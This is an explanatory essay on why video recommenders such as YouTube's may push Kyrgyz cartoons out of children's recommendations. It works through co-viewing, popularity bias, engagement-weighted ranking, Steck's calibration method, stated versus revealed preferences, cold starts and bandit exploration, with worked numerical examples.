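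*Between-User Collapse Under Popularity-Biased Feedback* (2026) derives a boundary beyond which differences between users collapse, and shows how to compute it from a trained model. In its experiments, settings a company could realistically deploy were far from this boundary. YouTube's models therefore probably do not treat all viewers alike, but a model could tell most viewers apart and still miss that some have chosen one small language.

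### The children's signal on YouTube

YouTube's recommendations respond quickly to children's viewing. In *Modeling Rabbit-Holes on YouTube* (2023), bots watched only videos from famous children's channels, and the experimenters recorded the recommendations on the welcome page after each one. The mix soon settled at 44.7% preschool videos, with 41.5% still aimed at adults. Watching preschool channels such as Little Baby Bum reduced the share of videos for adults the most. Some of this reflects YouTube's policy. In its *Frequently asked questions about “made for kids”*, the company tells creators that videos with that label are more likely to appear alongside other children's videos, but the answer doesn't mention language.

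The same explanation fits the adult persona in the Kyrgyz audit, which kept its Kyrgyz recommendations. Adults who play a Kyrgyz song or film probably go on to another, since a Russian song is a poor substitute for a Kyrgyz one, while a four-year-old may be just as happy with a Russian cartoon. Language would then be a good predictor of what adults watch next. Escher and colleagues also ran puppets that watched ten Kyrgyz videos for adults before the ten Kyrgyz cartoons, as if parent and child shared a phone, and their Kyrgyz recommendations did not fall significantly. Many of the videos that YouTube recommended most often to these puppets were Kyrgyz films, as one would expect if the adult's viewing had supplied the language signal. But these puppets had also watched twice as many Kyrgyz videos, which may be enough to explain the difference.

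The co-viewing explanation accounts less well for which videos replaced the Kyrgyz ones. In the invented example, Russian cartoons take over, but in the audit, English and wordless videos overtook Kyrgyz. The children observed in Bishkek watched mostly Russian, so co-viewing data from the city alone should have pushed the puppets toward Russian. To recommend English and wordless cartoons instead, the model would have had to learn from toddlers in many countries, whose viewing far outweighs Kyrgyzstan's. That is plausible for a global platform, but it is an extra assumption.

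Privacy rules are an alternative explanation for the gap between the child and adult personas. YouTube treats personal information from anyone watching children's content as coming from a child, whatever the viewer's age, and limits the data it collects and uses on those videos. Ten cartoons might therefore give it less viewing history to use than ten films. The Russian-child persona is evidence against this, because it also watched children's videos and its recommendations stayed mainly in Russian. YouTube could be defaulting to Russian for children in Bishkek, but then the Kyrgyz-child puppets should have drifted to Russian as well.

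YouTube could test the co-viewing explanation with its logs. If most views that follow a Kyrgyz cartoon were of other Kyrgyz cartoons, and the recommendations moved away from Kyrgyz anyway, something else would have to be the cause. The count should leave out views that came from recommendations, since these partly reflect the system under test. Researchers without access to the logs could ask families to donate their watch histories. They could also give puppet accounts two playlists, one of dubbed foreign cartoons that Russian-speaking children watch too, and one of folk tales with a mostly Kyrgyz-speaking audience. If co-viewing is the cause, the first group should lose its Kyrgyz recommendations sooner. If both groups lost them at the same speed, that would be evidence against the explanation.

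### Viewers with two languages

All of this assumes that children who watch a Kyrgyz cartoon often go on to something in another language. The fieldwork in Bishkek can't confirm this, because the fieldworkers recorded no child watching a Kyrgyz video.

A study in Wales provides some indirect evidence. Swansea University (2022) reports that its psychologists studied 800 pupils aged 13 to 15 at Welsh-medium schools, some with Welsh as their first language and some with English. Of 303 Welsh speakers, 209 used English "Often" or "Always" on social media, and the vast majority used it more than Welsh. If their video viewing is similar, the people most likely to watch a Welsh video have also watched many English ones. A model trained on their histories would learn that an English video is a likely next choice after a Welsh one.

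The pupils answered about social media in general, though, where a teenager may write in English because some friends don't read Welsh, which is a different decision from picking a video. The pupils were also much older than the audience for cartoons. Heavy use of English doesn't show that they would turn down Welsh. The researchers suggest that some of the pupils wanted to use Welsh online to raise their self-esteem, to put Welsh on a more equal footing with English or to connect with other Welsh speakers. A viewing log would record the English videos but not that wish.

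Bilingualism does not have to obscure a viewer's choice of language. Escher and colleagues observed that adults in Bishkek often mix Kyrgyz and Russian when they speak, while children do not. Yet it was the adult persona that continued to receive Kyrgyz recommendations. The languages people speak matter less here than what a video's audience tends to watch next.

### Popularity bias from the viewer's side

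A preference for Kyrgyz cartoons is also a minority taste, and recommenders have long served minority tastes badly. Popularity bias is the tendency to recommend popular items more often than viewers' own histories warrant. The best-known studies of how it affects different viewers are several years old, and they examine film recommendations made by algorithms much simpler than YouTube's.

Abdollahpouri, Burke and colleagues (2019), in *The Unfairness of Popularity Bias in Recommendation*, analysed about a million ratings by 6,040 users of MovieLens, a film recommendation site. They counted the top fifth of films as popular and ranked users by the share of popular films among those they had rated. The bottom fifth of users were the "niche" group, and more than half of the films they rated were unpopular. The top fifth were the "blockbuster" group, and on average, over 85% of the films they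 rated were popular. The remaining users were the "diverse" group.

The team tuned four algorithms to about the same precision and had each recommend ten films per user. All four raised the share of popular films for every group, and the niche group's recommendations were the furthest from what its members had rated. SVD++, a form of matrix factorisation, came closest to matching users' own mix of films. Item-to-item filtering, the algorithm most similar to YouTube's 2010 counts, raised the share of popular films the most.

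*Multi-sided Exposure Bias in Recommendation* (Abdollahpouri, 2020) extended the comparison to albums on the music site Last.fm, with similar results. It gives an example close to the Kyrgyz case, of a listener who prefers artists from their own culture, such as the Iranian musician Kayhan Kalhor, to international stars. *User-centered Evaluation of Popularity Bias in Recommender Systems* (Abdollahpouri, Mansoury and colleagues, 2021) shows the size of the effect on films most clearly. In its data, 111 films, under 3% of the catalogue, had received a fifth of all ratings. Item-to-item filtering took all its recommendations from those 111 films, even for the users with the most unusual tastes. Two forms of matrix factorisation took about 64% and 74% of their recommendations from the same films.

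The results for books were more mixed. Naghiaei, Rahmani and Dehghan (2022), in *The Unfairness of Popularity Bias in Book Recommendation*, repeated the 2019 study with nine algorithms and 88,552 ratings from the Book-Crossing website. Niche readers again got the least accurate recommendations and the ones furthest from their tastes. But three matrix-factorisation methods showed no tendency to recommend popular books more often. The researchers attribute this to the data, which had about 13 ratings per book, against 256 per film in MovieLens. They also ran every algorithm on its default settings. An algorithm can avoid popularity bias by recommending books at random, as their baseline did, so the absence of bias is reassuring only if the recommendations are also good. One method, WMF, combined high accuracy with fairly low bias for niche readers.

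People with unusual tastes do not always give a recommender less data. In the film study, the niche group had rated more films than the others. *Identifying and Upweighting Power-Niche Users to Mitigate Popularity Bias in Recommendations* (2025) reports the same pattern in several standard datasets, where a significant number of niche users were also highly active, and mainstream users were less often so. A child who has watched ten cartoons on a shared phone has given the recommender less data than these users, but watching more may not be enough to get a minority taste recognised.

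In data analysed in *Stay or Stray* (2026), close to half of the users who interacted mainly with niche items left the system, compared with a quarter of those who interacted mainly with popular ones. Those who left tended to click on items further down their lists. They may have left for reasons other than the recommendations, but each departure removes some of the viewing records that connect one niche item to another.

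Schirmer, Martynec and colleagues (2026) note in *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences* that earlier research has found recommenders serving people unequally by language, among other characteristics. Their own work, done partly at Amazon Music, is about measuring popularity bias and shows how an average can mislead. If someone plays both chart hits and obscure local bands, the average popularity of their songs is middling. A recommender could match that average with moderately popular songs and miss both kinds of music the person likes. A video recommender could likewise miss both the Russian hits and the little-known Kyrgyz cartoons that a child watches.

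Popularity bias alone doesn't fully explain the Kyrgyz puzzle. It could leave a viewer with less Kyrgyz than they had watched, but a newcomer's homepage presumably relies on popular videos even more, and at least a quarter of it was in Kyrgyz. To push the cartoon viewer below the newcomer's share, popularity has to operate within the videos the system has matched to the child. Kyrgyz cartoons may do badly among cartoons even if Kyrgyz songs and films do well among everything people in Bishkek watch.

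### Would it help if the model read the video?

A model that uses a video's sound, pictures and text can match it with similar videos even when few people have watched it. YouTube's newer models use all three, and Tandon reports that they handle recently uploaded and little-watched videos much better. For a Kyrgyz cartoon with 300 views, this should be a real improvement over counting shared viewers.

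How much content analysis helps with language depends on the data the model uses. The system in Google's content-based demonstration used only the pictures, and a clip from *Frozen* has the same pictures in Kyrgyz as in Russian. Google had also trained it to reproduce pairs of videos already linked by co-viewing, so if children watched the two versions interchangeably, the system would have learned to treat them as a good match. The generative model has data that is more useful for identifying language. In one stage of its training, half of the examples come from titles, descriptions, automatic captions and similar text, and the other half are watch histories that include channel names. A title in Kyrgyz or a channel called Balastan could indicate the language. The captions will be less useful if Google's software transcribes spoken Kyrgyz poorly.

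The newer model still uses co-viewing, through the training term that gives similar IDs to videos watched together. Where children switch freely between languages, this term would make the IDs of Kyrgyz and Russian cartoons more similar. But where a dubbed cartoon and its original have separate audiences, co-viewing could help the model tell them apart, which is hard to do from content alone because so much of it is the same. He and colleagues found that 96.7% of videos had a unique ID with this term and 91.8% without it, so viewing data does help distinguish some videos that look alike.

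Language models may add their own skew to recommendations. *Revealing Potential Biases in LLM-Based Recommender Systems in the Cold Start Setting* (2025) tested Gemma 3 12B, a freely available Google language model, as a film recommender. With no information about the user, it recommended mostly Western films. The Western share was 48.0% for "a Chinese" user and 22.0% for "a Japanese" user, so one word about the user could change the results substantially. YouTube's model probably retains less of this skew. In tests by He and colleagues, after training on YouTube's data, a model that started from a pre-trained language model reached a recall of 0.28, compared with 0.27 for one that did not. This suggests that the earlier knowledge had little effect by then.

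Systems that read text can treat language as a strong signal. *The Language of the Question Selects the Market* (2026) tested a search tool that writes its answers with a language model, asking it to recommend businesses. The language of the question determined whether local suppliers appeared, and in two of the four countries, changing the language replaced almost the entire list. Location also mattered, and in a second category of business the language made no difference. However, a child who taps on cartoons only implies a choice of language, rather than stating it outright as someone typing a question does.

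Reading the video could therefore help a child whose language the model had missed, but not the child in the invented example, where the model had correctly identified Kyrgyz and 75 of the next 100 views were still in other languages. YouTube could find out which of these problems it has. He and colleagues have already trained one model with the co-viewing term and one without. Comparing the languages of the videos each model recommends to viewers who had just watched Kyrgyz cartoons would show whether co-viewing was reducing recommendations in Kyrgyz.

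## Why can ranking by predicted engagement squeeze out a smaller interest?

Even if the recommender has fetched the eleventh Kyrgyz cartoon and correctly estimated how likely the child is to pick it, the cartoon can still lose its place at the ranking stage, because a ranking score usually depends on more than that likelihood.

### A score built from predictions

A common way to rank videos is to predict several things the viewer might do with each one, multiply each prediction by a weight, and add up the results:

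score = w₁ × (chance of a click) + w₂ × (expected minutes watched) + w₃ × (chance of a like) + …

The platform chooses the weights. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) note in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* that Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement in April 2023, from retweeting a post to lingering on it for at least two minutes. YouTube said in 2021 that its system follows no set formula and that the importance of each signal varies between viewers. The weighted sum therefore simplifies YouTube's ranking, although YouTube's 2016 objective, expected watch time per impression, fits the sum if only minutes watched have a weight.

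Ranking by expected watch time can favour a video that a child is less likely to choose. In an invented example, a child has a 30% chance of picking a Kyrgyz cartoon and would then watch it for 4 minutes, so its expected watch time is 0.30 × 4 = 1.2 minutes. The child has only a 25% chance of picking a Russian hit but would watch it for 8 minutes, which gives 2.0 minutes, so the hit ranks first. Adding clicks to the score would put the cartoon first only if one click counted for more than 16 minutes of viewing.

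A platform can also add a bonus to the scores of a chosen kind of video. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a field experiment in which a platform did this for videos reminding people to sleep, adding a small constant to their scores for some users and only late at night. In the invented example, any bonus above 0.8 would put the Kyrgyz cartoon first without changing the predictions about the child.

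The extra minutes don't necessarily mean that the child likes the hit more. A child who watches all of a four-minute cartoon and half of a sixteen-minute episode would produce the same figures. Tubefilter (2021) reports that a user asked Cristos Goodrow of YouTube whether watching half of a five-minute video is better or worse than watching three minutes of a ten-minute one. He answered that it depends on which video the viewer is more likely to find satisfying.

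Video length might help explain why the adult persona in the audit kept its Kyrgyz recommendations and the child persona did not, since a viewer can spend an hour or more watching a Kyrgyz film. This is a guess. Adults also search for songs, which are short, and Escher and colleagues compared the languages of the recommended videos but not their lengths.

### The most accurate list can be all one genre

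A smaller interest can also disappear when every view counts the same. *Calibrated Recommendations* (Steck, 2018), a paper from Netflix, uses the example of a viewer who has played 70 romance films and 30 action films. The recommender must list the ten films this viewer is most likely to play.

Suppose a recommender's only information is that 70% of a viewer's choices are romance and 30% are action. Predicting romance every time is right 70% of the time. Predicting romance 70% of the time and action 30% of the time, at random, is right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). The most accurate list is therefore ten romance films.

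Knowing more about individual films may not get any action films recommended. The chance that the viewer plays a film is the chance of choosing its genre multiplied by the chance of choosing that film within the genre. Using film ratings from MovieLens, Steck estimates that the top romance film is about 2.1 times as likely a choice within its genre as the tenth. The viewer is 70/30, or 2.33, times as likely to choose romance as action. If the top film in each genre is equally likely to be chosen within its genre, the tenth romance film is 2.33/2.1, or about 1.1, times as likely to be played as the top action film, so romance again takes all ten places.

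The outcome is sensitive to the exact split. For a viewer with 65 romance films and 35 action films, the ratio between genres is 1.86, less than 2.1, so the best action film would get a place.

The recommender's predictions for this viewer are correct, and the imbalance comes from sorting the films by probability. Drawing films at random in line with their probabilities would preserve the 70–30 mix but produce more misses. In the earlier example, a child's next 100 views would be 60 Russian cartoons, 25 Kyrgyz ones and 15 wordless ones. The example assumed that YouTube recommends videos in proportion to predicted views, so 25% of the child's recommendations were Kyrgyz. If YouTube instead fills six places with the videos the child is most likely to watch, the child may get no Kyrgyz cartoons. On Steck's assumption about the top titles, this happens when the sixth most popular Russian cartoon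 gets more than about 42% as many views as the first.

*Reconciling the accuracy-diversity trade-off in recommendations* (2023) traces the problem to a measure of accuracy that ignores how much people can watch. Someone who will watch one film tonight gains little from an eighth romance film, because the first seven probably include a good one. A few action films add more value, in case the viewer is in the mood for action. Under the paper's assumptions about how films vary, the *n*th film from a genre adds 1/*n* as much value as the first. The seventh romance film then adds 0.7/7 = 0.1 and the third action film adds 0.3/3 = 0.1, while an eighth romance film would add 0.0875. The best list of ten therefore has seven romance films and three action films, the same mix as the viewer's history.

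But if the viewer watches all ten films, the all-romance list is best again. A small child in a long autoplay session is probably closer to that case than an adult choosing one film for the evening is.

### Measuring the imbalance and correcting it

Steck calls a list calibrated if its mix of categories matches the mix in the viewer's history. To measure how far a list departs from that, he uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions:

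C = Σ p(g) × ln( p(g) / q̃(g) )

Here the sum covers all genres, p(g) is genre g's share of the history, and q̃(g) is 99% of its share of the recommendations plus 1% of its share of the history. Without that 1%, a genre that appears in the history but not in the recommendations would make the divergence infinite.

For example, a bilingual child whose history is 70% Russian and 30% Kyrgyz might get a list of ten Russian videos. The adjusted shares are 0.997 for Russian and 0.003 for Kyrgyz. The divergence is 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.997) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.003), or −0.25 + 1.38 = 1.13. Replacing one Russian video with a Kyrgyz one cuts this to 0.15, replacing two cuts it to 0.03, and replacing three cuts it to zero. Most of the penalty is for leaving Kyrgyz out entirely. The measure also penalises a fall from 2% to 1% more than a fall from 50% to 49%, which is useful for small languages.

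To correct a list, Steck re-ranks the recommender's output. He looks for the set of videos with the highest value of

(1 − λ) × (total predicted score) − λ × C

where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much calibration counts. Suppose the ten best Russian videos have a total score of 0.70, and a list of seven Russian and three Kyrgyz videos has a total of 0.66. With λ at 0, the all-Russian list wins. With λ at 0.5, the all-Russian list gets 0.35 − 0.57 = −0.22 and the mixed list gets 0.33. The mixed list wins at any λ above about 0.034. Comparing every possible list would take too long in practice, so the software builds one step by step, each time adding the video that most improves the total.

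Steck tested the method on about 10 million film "plays", which he inferred from MovieLens ratings of four stars or more. He hid some of these plays and measured recall, the share of the hidden films that appeared in the recommender's list.

| λ | Recall, top ten | Divergence, top ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no calibration) | 0.209 | 0.677 |
| 0.2 | 0.209 | 0.465 |
| 0.5 | 0.199 | 0.274 |
| 0.8 | 0.170 | 0.128 |
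| 0.99 | 0.090 | 0.054 |

At 0.2, the correction removed almost a third of the divergence without reducing recall. Near-complete calibration reduced recall by more than half. But people had already chosen the hidden films, so the test can't show whether they would have been happier with the calibrated lists. Most of the studies in a later survey, also titled *Calibrated Recommendations* (2025), follow Steck's framework.

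The method works for languages as well as genres, with a separate divergence term and weight for each. Calibrating only by genre would do nothing to keep Kyrgyz videos in a child's recommendations, because ten Russian cartoons would perfectly match the genre of the ten Kyrgyz cartoons the child has watched.

### Viewers with one language and viewers with two

Steck's argument applies only indirectly to the audit. The Kyrgyz-child puppets had watched ten Kyrgyz videos and nothing else, so they had no larger interest to crowd out Kyrgyz. For a viewer like that, the most accurate list and the calibrated list should both be entirely in Kyrgyz.

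The puppets' random clicks then gave them mixed histories, but probably not mixed enough to make Kyrgyz the smaller interest. If a puppet opened five videos during its walk and none was in Kyrgyz, ten of its 15 videos would still be Kyrgyz, so a calibrated screen of six would have four Kyrgyz videos. By the eighth step, the actual share was about one in six. For Kyrgyz to count as the minority interest, the recommender would have had to give the latest clicks much more weight than the first ten videos. That is possible, since Steck's formula can give recent videos more weight, and YouTube's sidebar depends mainly on the video now playing.

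The argument is more relevant to the families in Bishkek, whose members often shared a device. If older children watch Russian bloggers on a phone and a toddler sometimes watches Kyrgyz songs on it, the phone's viewing history will be mostly Russian. Steck warns that recommendations for a shared account can crowd out the interests of its less active users. The audit's experiment with shared devices didn't test this, because the simulated adult and child were equally active, watching ten videos each.

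### Do popular items distort the mix?

Popularity bias could also upset calibration, because a system that over-recommends popular films may also over-recommend their genres. In *The Impact of Popularity Bias on Fairness and Calibration in Recommendation*, Abdollahpouri, Mansoury and colleagues (2019) looked for a link between the two in MovieLens data and in 173,676 ratings from Yahoo Movies. They sorted users into ten groups by the average popularity of the films each user had rated. For each group, they compared the mix of genres in the ratings with the mix in the recommendations, using the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical mixes and 1 for mixes with no genres in common.

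All five algorithms they tested were worse calibrated for the group with the most unusual tastes than for the group with the most mainstream ones. With item-to-item filtering on MovieLens, the distances were 0.418 for the first group and 0.250 for the second. The films it recommended to the first group were, on average, about 13 times as popular as the films those users had rated, compared with about one and a half times for the mainstream group. However, few MovieLens users fell into either group.

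Abdollahpouri and colleagues also report that the algorithms with more popularity bias had worse calibration overall. Their published figures support this for Yahoo Movies, but less clearly for MovieLens. On MovieLens, SVD++ raised popularity the least in both extreme groups, yet it was more miscalibrated than item-to-item filtering in both (0.556 against 0.418 for users with unusual tastes). Reducing popularity bias may therefore not be enough to restore a viewer's own mix. The researchers believe that popularity bias causes miscalibration, but acknowledge that their experiments show only a correlation. The abstract of a later version, *The Connection Between Popularity Bias, Calibration, and Fairness in Recommendation* (2020), replaces "strong correlation" with "connection".

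*Investigating Popularity Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems Employed in the Entertainment Domain* (2025) also found the worst calibration among users with little interest in popular items. These users generally also had the largest increase in popularity between the items they had chosen and those recommended to them, except on the music site Last.fm. The paper attributes the exception to its measure, which ignores repeated listening. Such a measure could mislead on YouTube too, since the children in Bishkek watched videos repeatedly.

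### What people watch and what they say they want

Calibration uses a viewer's history as the standard for a good list. But people sometimes watch things they would rather not have watched. Economists distinguish between revealed preferences, inferred from behaviour, and stated preferences, which people report.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may have been hoping that the host would take the bowl away. In their mathematical model, every viewer has a reflective side and an impulsive side. After each video, the reflective side wants to continue with probability q. The impulsive side carries on to the next video with probability p, even if the reflective side has had enough. A video has an average value of v while the reflective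 side is still interested, and none afterwards. Watching it always costs W, the value of doing something else. The average session length T and the average net benefit S are then

T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first part of each formula covers the videos that the viewer wanted, and the second part covers the ones watched on impulse.

Take v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.8, so the viewer wants five videos on average. With no impulsive viewing (p = 0), the session is five videos long and the benefit is 10. Raising p to 0.5 lengthens the session to six videos and lowers the benefit to 9. At p = 0.9, the viewer watches 14 videos for a benefit of 1. Above about 0.91, the benefit is negative and the viewer stops visiting. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if a platform can change only p, sessions are longest where the benefit reaches zero. The platform in the model is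 trying to make viewers happy, but if it tracked only session length, it would see steady improvement until the viewer quit.

Maximising engagement is still close to the best a platform can do if no videos are very "moreish" (have a high p) and all are worth about the same. The model's two goals conflict only if the most engaging videos are more moreish, or if they hold the viewer's interest for longer but are each worth less.

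The model also covers feeds that mix several kinds of video, whose p, q and v are weighted averages. As an invented example, suppose Kyrgyz folk tales have v = 3 and p = 0.5, while international hits have v = 2.5 and p = 0.85, with W and q as before. A feed of folk tales alone gives sessions of 6 videos and a benefit of 9. Hits alone give 10.7 videos and a benefit of 1.8, and an even mix gives 7.1 videos and a benefit of 6.7. A platform that maximised session length would drop the folk tales, although the viewer would be better off with any share of them than with none. The audit does not show that Kyrgyz videos are less moreish than others. A catchy Kyrgyz song might be more moreish, and the same platform would then recommend too much Kyrgyz.

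Milli and colleagues measured the gap between engagement and stated preference on Twitter. In February 2023, they recruited 806 American users and collected, for each user, the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown them and the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. The users answered questions about these tweets in random order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

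Twitter users rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher overall than those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political tweets lower, by 0.18. Earlier experiments at Twitter had found that people spent more time on the platform when they had the algorithm. Time spent was therefore a poor guide to what these users said they wanted, at least in politics. The overall result gives less reason for concern, since the algorithm did no worse than the chronological feed.

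The team then re-ranked each user's roughly twenty tweets by stated preference and kept the top ten. The new feeds were less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, but almost all of the reduction in partisanship came from removing tweets from the other political side. So ranking by what people say they want can also squeeze out a category. But a platform has far more than twenty posts to choose from, and might find some from the other side that users would welcome. The study also covered adults reading tweets at one point in time, so it is only loosely comparable to children watching cartoons.

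How a platform asks viewers what they want may also matter. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), 48% of participants preferred a feed built from an interview about what they wanted, and 29% preferred the baseline feed. When other participants specified their feed through a structured manual process, 33% preferred the result and 28% the baseline, a difference that was not statistically significant.

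A platform in Bishkek would also have to decide whether to ask parents or children what they want. Parents wanted more Kyrgyz, while many children preferred Russian, and some told interviewers they were ashamed of how they spoke Kyrgyz. Asking the children could lead to even fewer Kyrgyz recommendations than relying on their watch time.

### YouTube's reply

YouTube says it measures satisfaction as well as engagement. In the company's 2021 post, Goodrow explains that it added watch time in 2012 because people were clicking on videos that were not what they wanted. Views immediately fell by 20%. YouTube later began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and it counts time as "valued watchtime" only if the viewer gives four or five. Most viewings produce no rating, so a model trained on the ratings predicts the missing ones. The company tests those predictions against ratings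 it kept out of the training.

This could change the order in the watch-time example. If the child had a 90% chance of valuing the Kyrgyz cartoon and a 50% chance of valuing the Russian hit, the expected valued minutes would be 1.08 for the cartoon and 1.0 for the hit, so the cartoon would come first. If the chances were equal, the hit would still come first.

These surveys have limits in a case like the Kyrgyz one. They cover only videos people have watched, so they can't show whether viewers wanted videos that never appeared. Small children can't fill them in, and speakers of a small language will give few answers to learn from. Milli and colleagues add that platforms rarely observe stated preferences, which leaves engagement as the main target for ranking.

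Goodrow also says that YouTube's responsibility to its users and to society can override all of these signals. The company demotes misinformation and "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules. Demoting videos does not always reduce engagement. Watch time rose by 0.5% over the two and a half months after YouTube demoted salacious, tabloid-style videos. In 2017 the company began checking its models for fairness to protected groups, such as LGBTQ+ people. Goodrow mentions no similar check for speakers of small languages in the post.

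Wang and colleagues masked the terms of the newer ranking reward, so people outside the company can't tell how much weight the survey answers have in it.

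## Why might a new user see more of a category than someone who watches it?

At least a quarter of the videos on the newcomer's homepage in Bishkek were in Kyrgyz, although YouTube had no viewing history to go on. Engineers call this lack of history a cold start. In a cold start, the platform usually recommends whatever is popular in the viewer's area.

In January 2022, YouTube's explanation of its recommendations listed the viewer's country and the time of day as "context signals". If YouTube considers only the country and not the town, new users in Kochkor and Bishkek would see much the same homepage, as they did in the audit. Kyrgyz could appear often on both homepages because a national popularity list includes the songs and films that adults watch, which recommendations based on children's viewing would mostly leave out.

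Location also affects what YouTube suggests. In *What's “Up Next”?*, Matamoros-Fernández, Gray and colleagues (2021) collected the suggestions beside videos about coronavirus, feminism and beauty for 47 days in 2020. Their software connected from Australia without sending identifying cookies, and YouTube still suggested Australian channels.

The language setting may also have raised the newcomer's share of Kyrgyz videos. Every puppet in the Kyrgyz audit used a browser set to Kyrgyz, while many families in Bishkek presumably set their phones to Russian. Escher and colleagues didn't test newcomers with a Russian setting, so we don't know how much of the Kyrgyz on the newcomer's homepage was due to the browser setting. The puppets that watched cartoons had the same setting, and their Kyrgyz recommendations still fell.

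Google may already have data about a real newcomer to YouTube, because it collects data through trackers on other websites. Chouaki, Nazir and Siby (2026), in *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube*, had puppets read news articles elsewhere and then return to YouTube. The recommended videos became slightly more similar to known false claims in Chrome, but not in Brave, a browser that blocks trackers. These results are preliminary, but a family that reads Kyrgyz news sites might get a different first homepage from the one the audit's isolated browsers recorded.

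### Does the newcomer's homepage still exist?

In August 2023 YouTube began removing the video feed from some homepages, leaving a search bar and a menu. The change applied to people who had watch history switched off and "no significant prior watch history", according to the announcement quoted in Pixel Envy's *YouTube No Longer Suggests Videos on the Homepage*. Android Authority (2023) reported that the change would reach all users within a few months.

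Reports differ on whether signed-out viewers kept their recommendations. According to Neowin's *YouTube will remove recommended videos for users with turned-off watch history*, they would. 9to5Google reported that these viewers also lost their recommendations in August, then got them back for a while. YouTube told the site that the return was an error and that the rollout was continuing. Danshyna (2024), in *YouTube stopped showing recommendations after logging out of Google account*, reported that by March 2024 signed-out viewers were getting a message telling them to search, and that even several searches didn't bring the videos back.

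YouTube's current help pages are not entirely clear about whether new users get homepage recommendations. *View, delete or turn watch history on or off* gives a new user who hasn't watched anything as an example of someone who loses them, although the rule applies only to viewers who have also opted out. Another page says that the Home tab will show recommendations once viewers start watching videos. Chouaki and colleagues found that a fresh, signed-out browser got no homepage recommendations until it had played at least one video.

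The audit's 464 newcomers each recorded six recommendations without watching anything, so the old homepage must still have been working for them. The team may have run them before the change, during the error, or before the rollout reached Kyrgyzstan. They needed no search terms, so they could have run well before the puppets that watched cartoons. If the two experiments were many months apart, changes to YouTube in between could explain part of the difference between newcomers and children.

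Anyone repeating the audit now would probably need a different baseline, because a child's homepage can't show fewer Kyrgyz videos than a blank one. Chouaki and colleagues had each puppet watch a sports video and used the resulting homepage as the baseline. In Kyrgyzstan, that first video would have to give no hint of a language. It might work to have each puppet watch a wordless clip chosen at random from a few on different subjects.

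### The bandit problem

A platform also has to decide how much to experiment. Mathematicians study this choice as the multi-armed bandit problem, named after slot machines. A gambler faces a row of machines with unknown payouts, and any coin spent testing one can't be spent on the best machine found so far.

Suppose YouTube has shown children a Kyrgyz cartoon 10 times and they watched it 3 times. It has shown them a Russian cartoon 1,000 times and they watched it 350 times. The averages are 30% and 35%. A greedy recommender always picks the video with the highest average so far, so it picks the Russian cartoon.

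But ten showings are not much evidence. If 40% of children would watch the Kyrgyz cartoon, there would be a 38% chance of three or fewer views in the first ten showings. A greedy recommender would then never show it again unless the Russian cartoon's average fell below 30%.

The upper-confidence rule gives a bonus to options that the platform knows little about:

score = average + √(2 ln N / n)

Here N is the total number of showings (1,010) and n is the number for the video being scored. The Kyrgyz cartoon scores 0.30 + 1.18 = 1.48 and the Russian one scores 0.35 + 0.12 = 0.47, so the Kyrgyz cartoon comes next. The 1.48 is a deliberately optimistic score, not a forecast of the share of children who will watch, and it shrinks as evidence comes in.

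If children keep watching the Kyrgyz cartoon 30% of the time, this optimistic rule shows it about 490 more times before showing the Russian one again, and the platform loses about 25 views. If the true figure is 40%, the platform has found a better cartoon that greedy choice would have missed.

Real systems have too many videos to test each one from scratch. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used a neural linear bandit, which estimates uncertainty from the features a neural network has learned, so evidence about one video carries over to similar ones. This could work against a Kyrgyz cartoon if the network represents it like any other cartoon. Its estimated uncertainty would then be low because of data on Russian cartoons, and the system would give it little exploration bonus.

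### Testing videos and testing viewers

Su and colleagues distinguish item exploration from user exploration, and the two could affect the Kyrgyz child in opposite ways. Item exploration gives little-known videos a chance to find an audience, which should help Kyrgyz cartoons. User exploration offers viewers something outside their known interests, which may well mean fewer Kyrgyz cartoons for this child.

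Su and colleagues studied item exploration on a short-video platform with billions of users. They reserved some places for new and little-watched videos. Once a video had received a set number of positive interactions, it no longer qualified for these places and had to compete normally.

An ordinary A/B test can't measure the benefit, because both groups of viewers share one catalogue. If one group discovers a good video, the system can recommend it to the other group too. The team therefore split the videos as well as the viewers, for example giving 5% of viewers access to only 5% of the catalogue.

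With reserved places, 119.4% more videos passed 100 positive interactions within a week after their extra showings ended, and 58.5% more passed 1,000. Over three months, about 50% more videos passed each threshold from 10,000 to 10 million. So the extra showings uncovered some future hits as well as videos with small audiences.

A company could still easily explore too little, because, as Su and colleagues note, regular A/B tests of exploration often find no change in engagement, or even a loss, while the benefits take much longer to appear. The places also aren't reserved for small languages. In this experiment, the system picked candidates that resembled the viewer's past viewing and then ranked them as usual, so a little-watched Kyrgyz cartoon might lose a reserved place to a little-watched Russian one.

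Much of the recent work on user exploration uses a language model to guess what else a viewer might like. In *LLMs for User Interest Exploration in Large-scale Recommendation Systems* (2024), Google's Gemini received two groups of similar videos from a user's history and proposed a new group. *User Feedback Alignment for LLM-powered Exploration in Large-scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) also took users' reactions into account, and reports recommendations that were more novel and better than those of existing models. *Serendipitous Recommendation with Multimodal LLM* (2025) used Gemini to analyse the videos themselves. In a live test of more than 30 days, this method increased novelty more than the alternatives did, including a model based on a neural linear bandit.

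The system in *LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale* (2026) wrote a description of each user's interests. For every request, it picked one existing interest and one new interest to explore. Users explored more topics that were new to them, which the paper attributes mainly to the exploratory interests. *NEXT* (2026) added another language-model source to a platform with about 100 million users. Watch time rose by 0.53% and the number of different videos shown by 0.51%.

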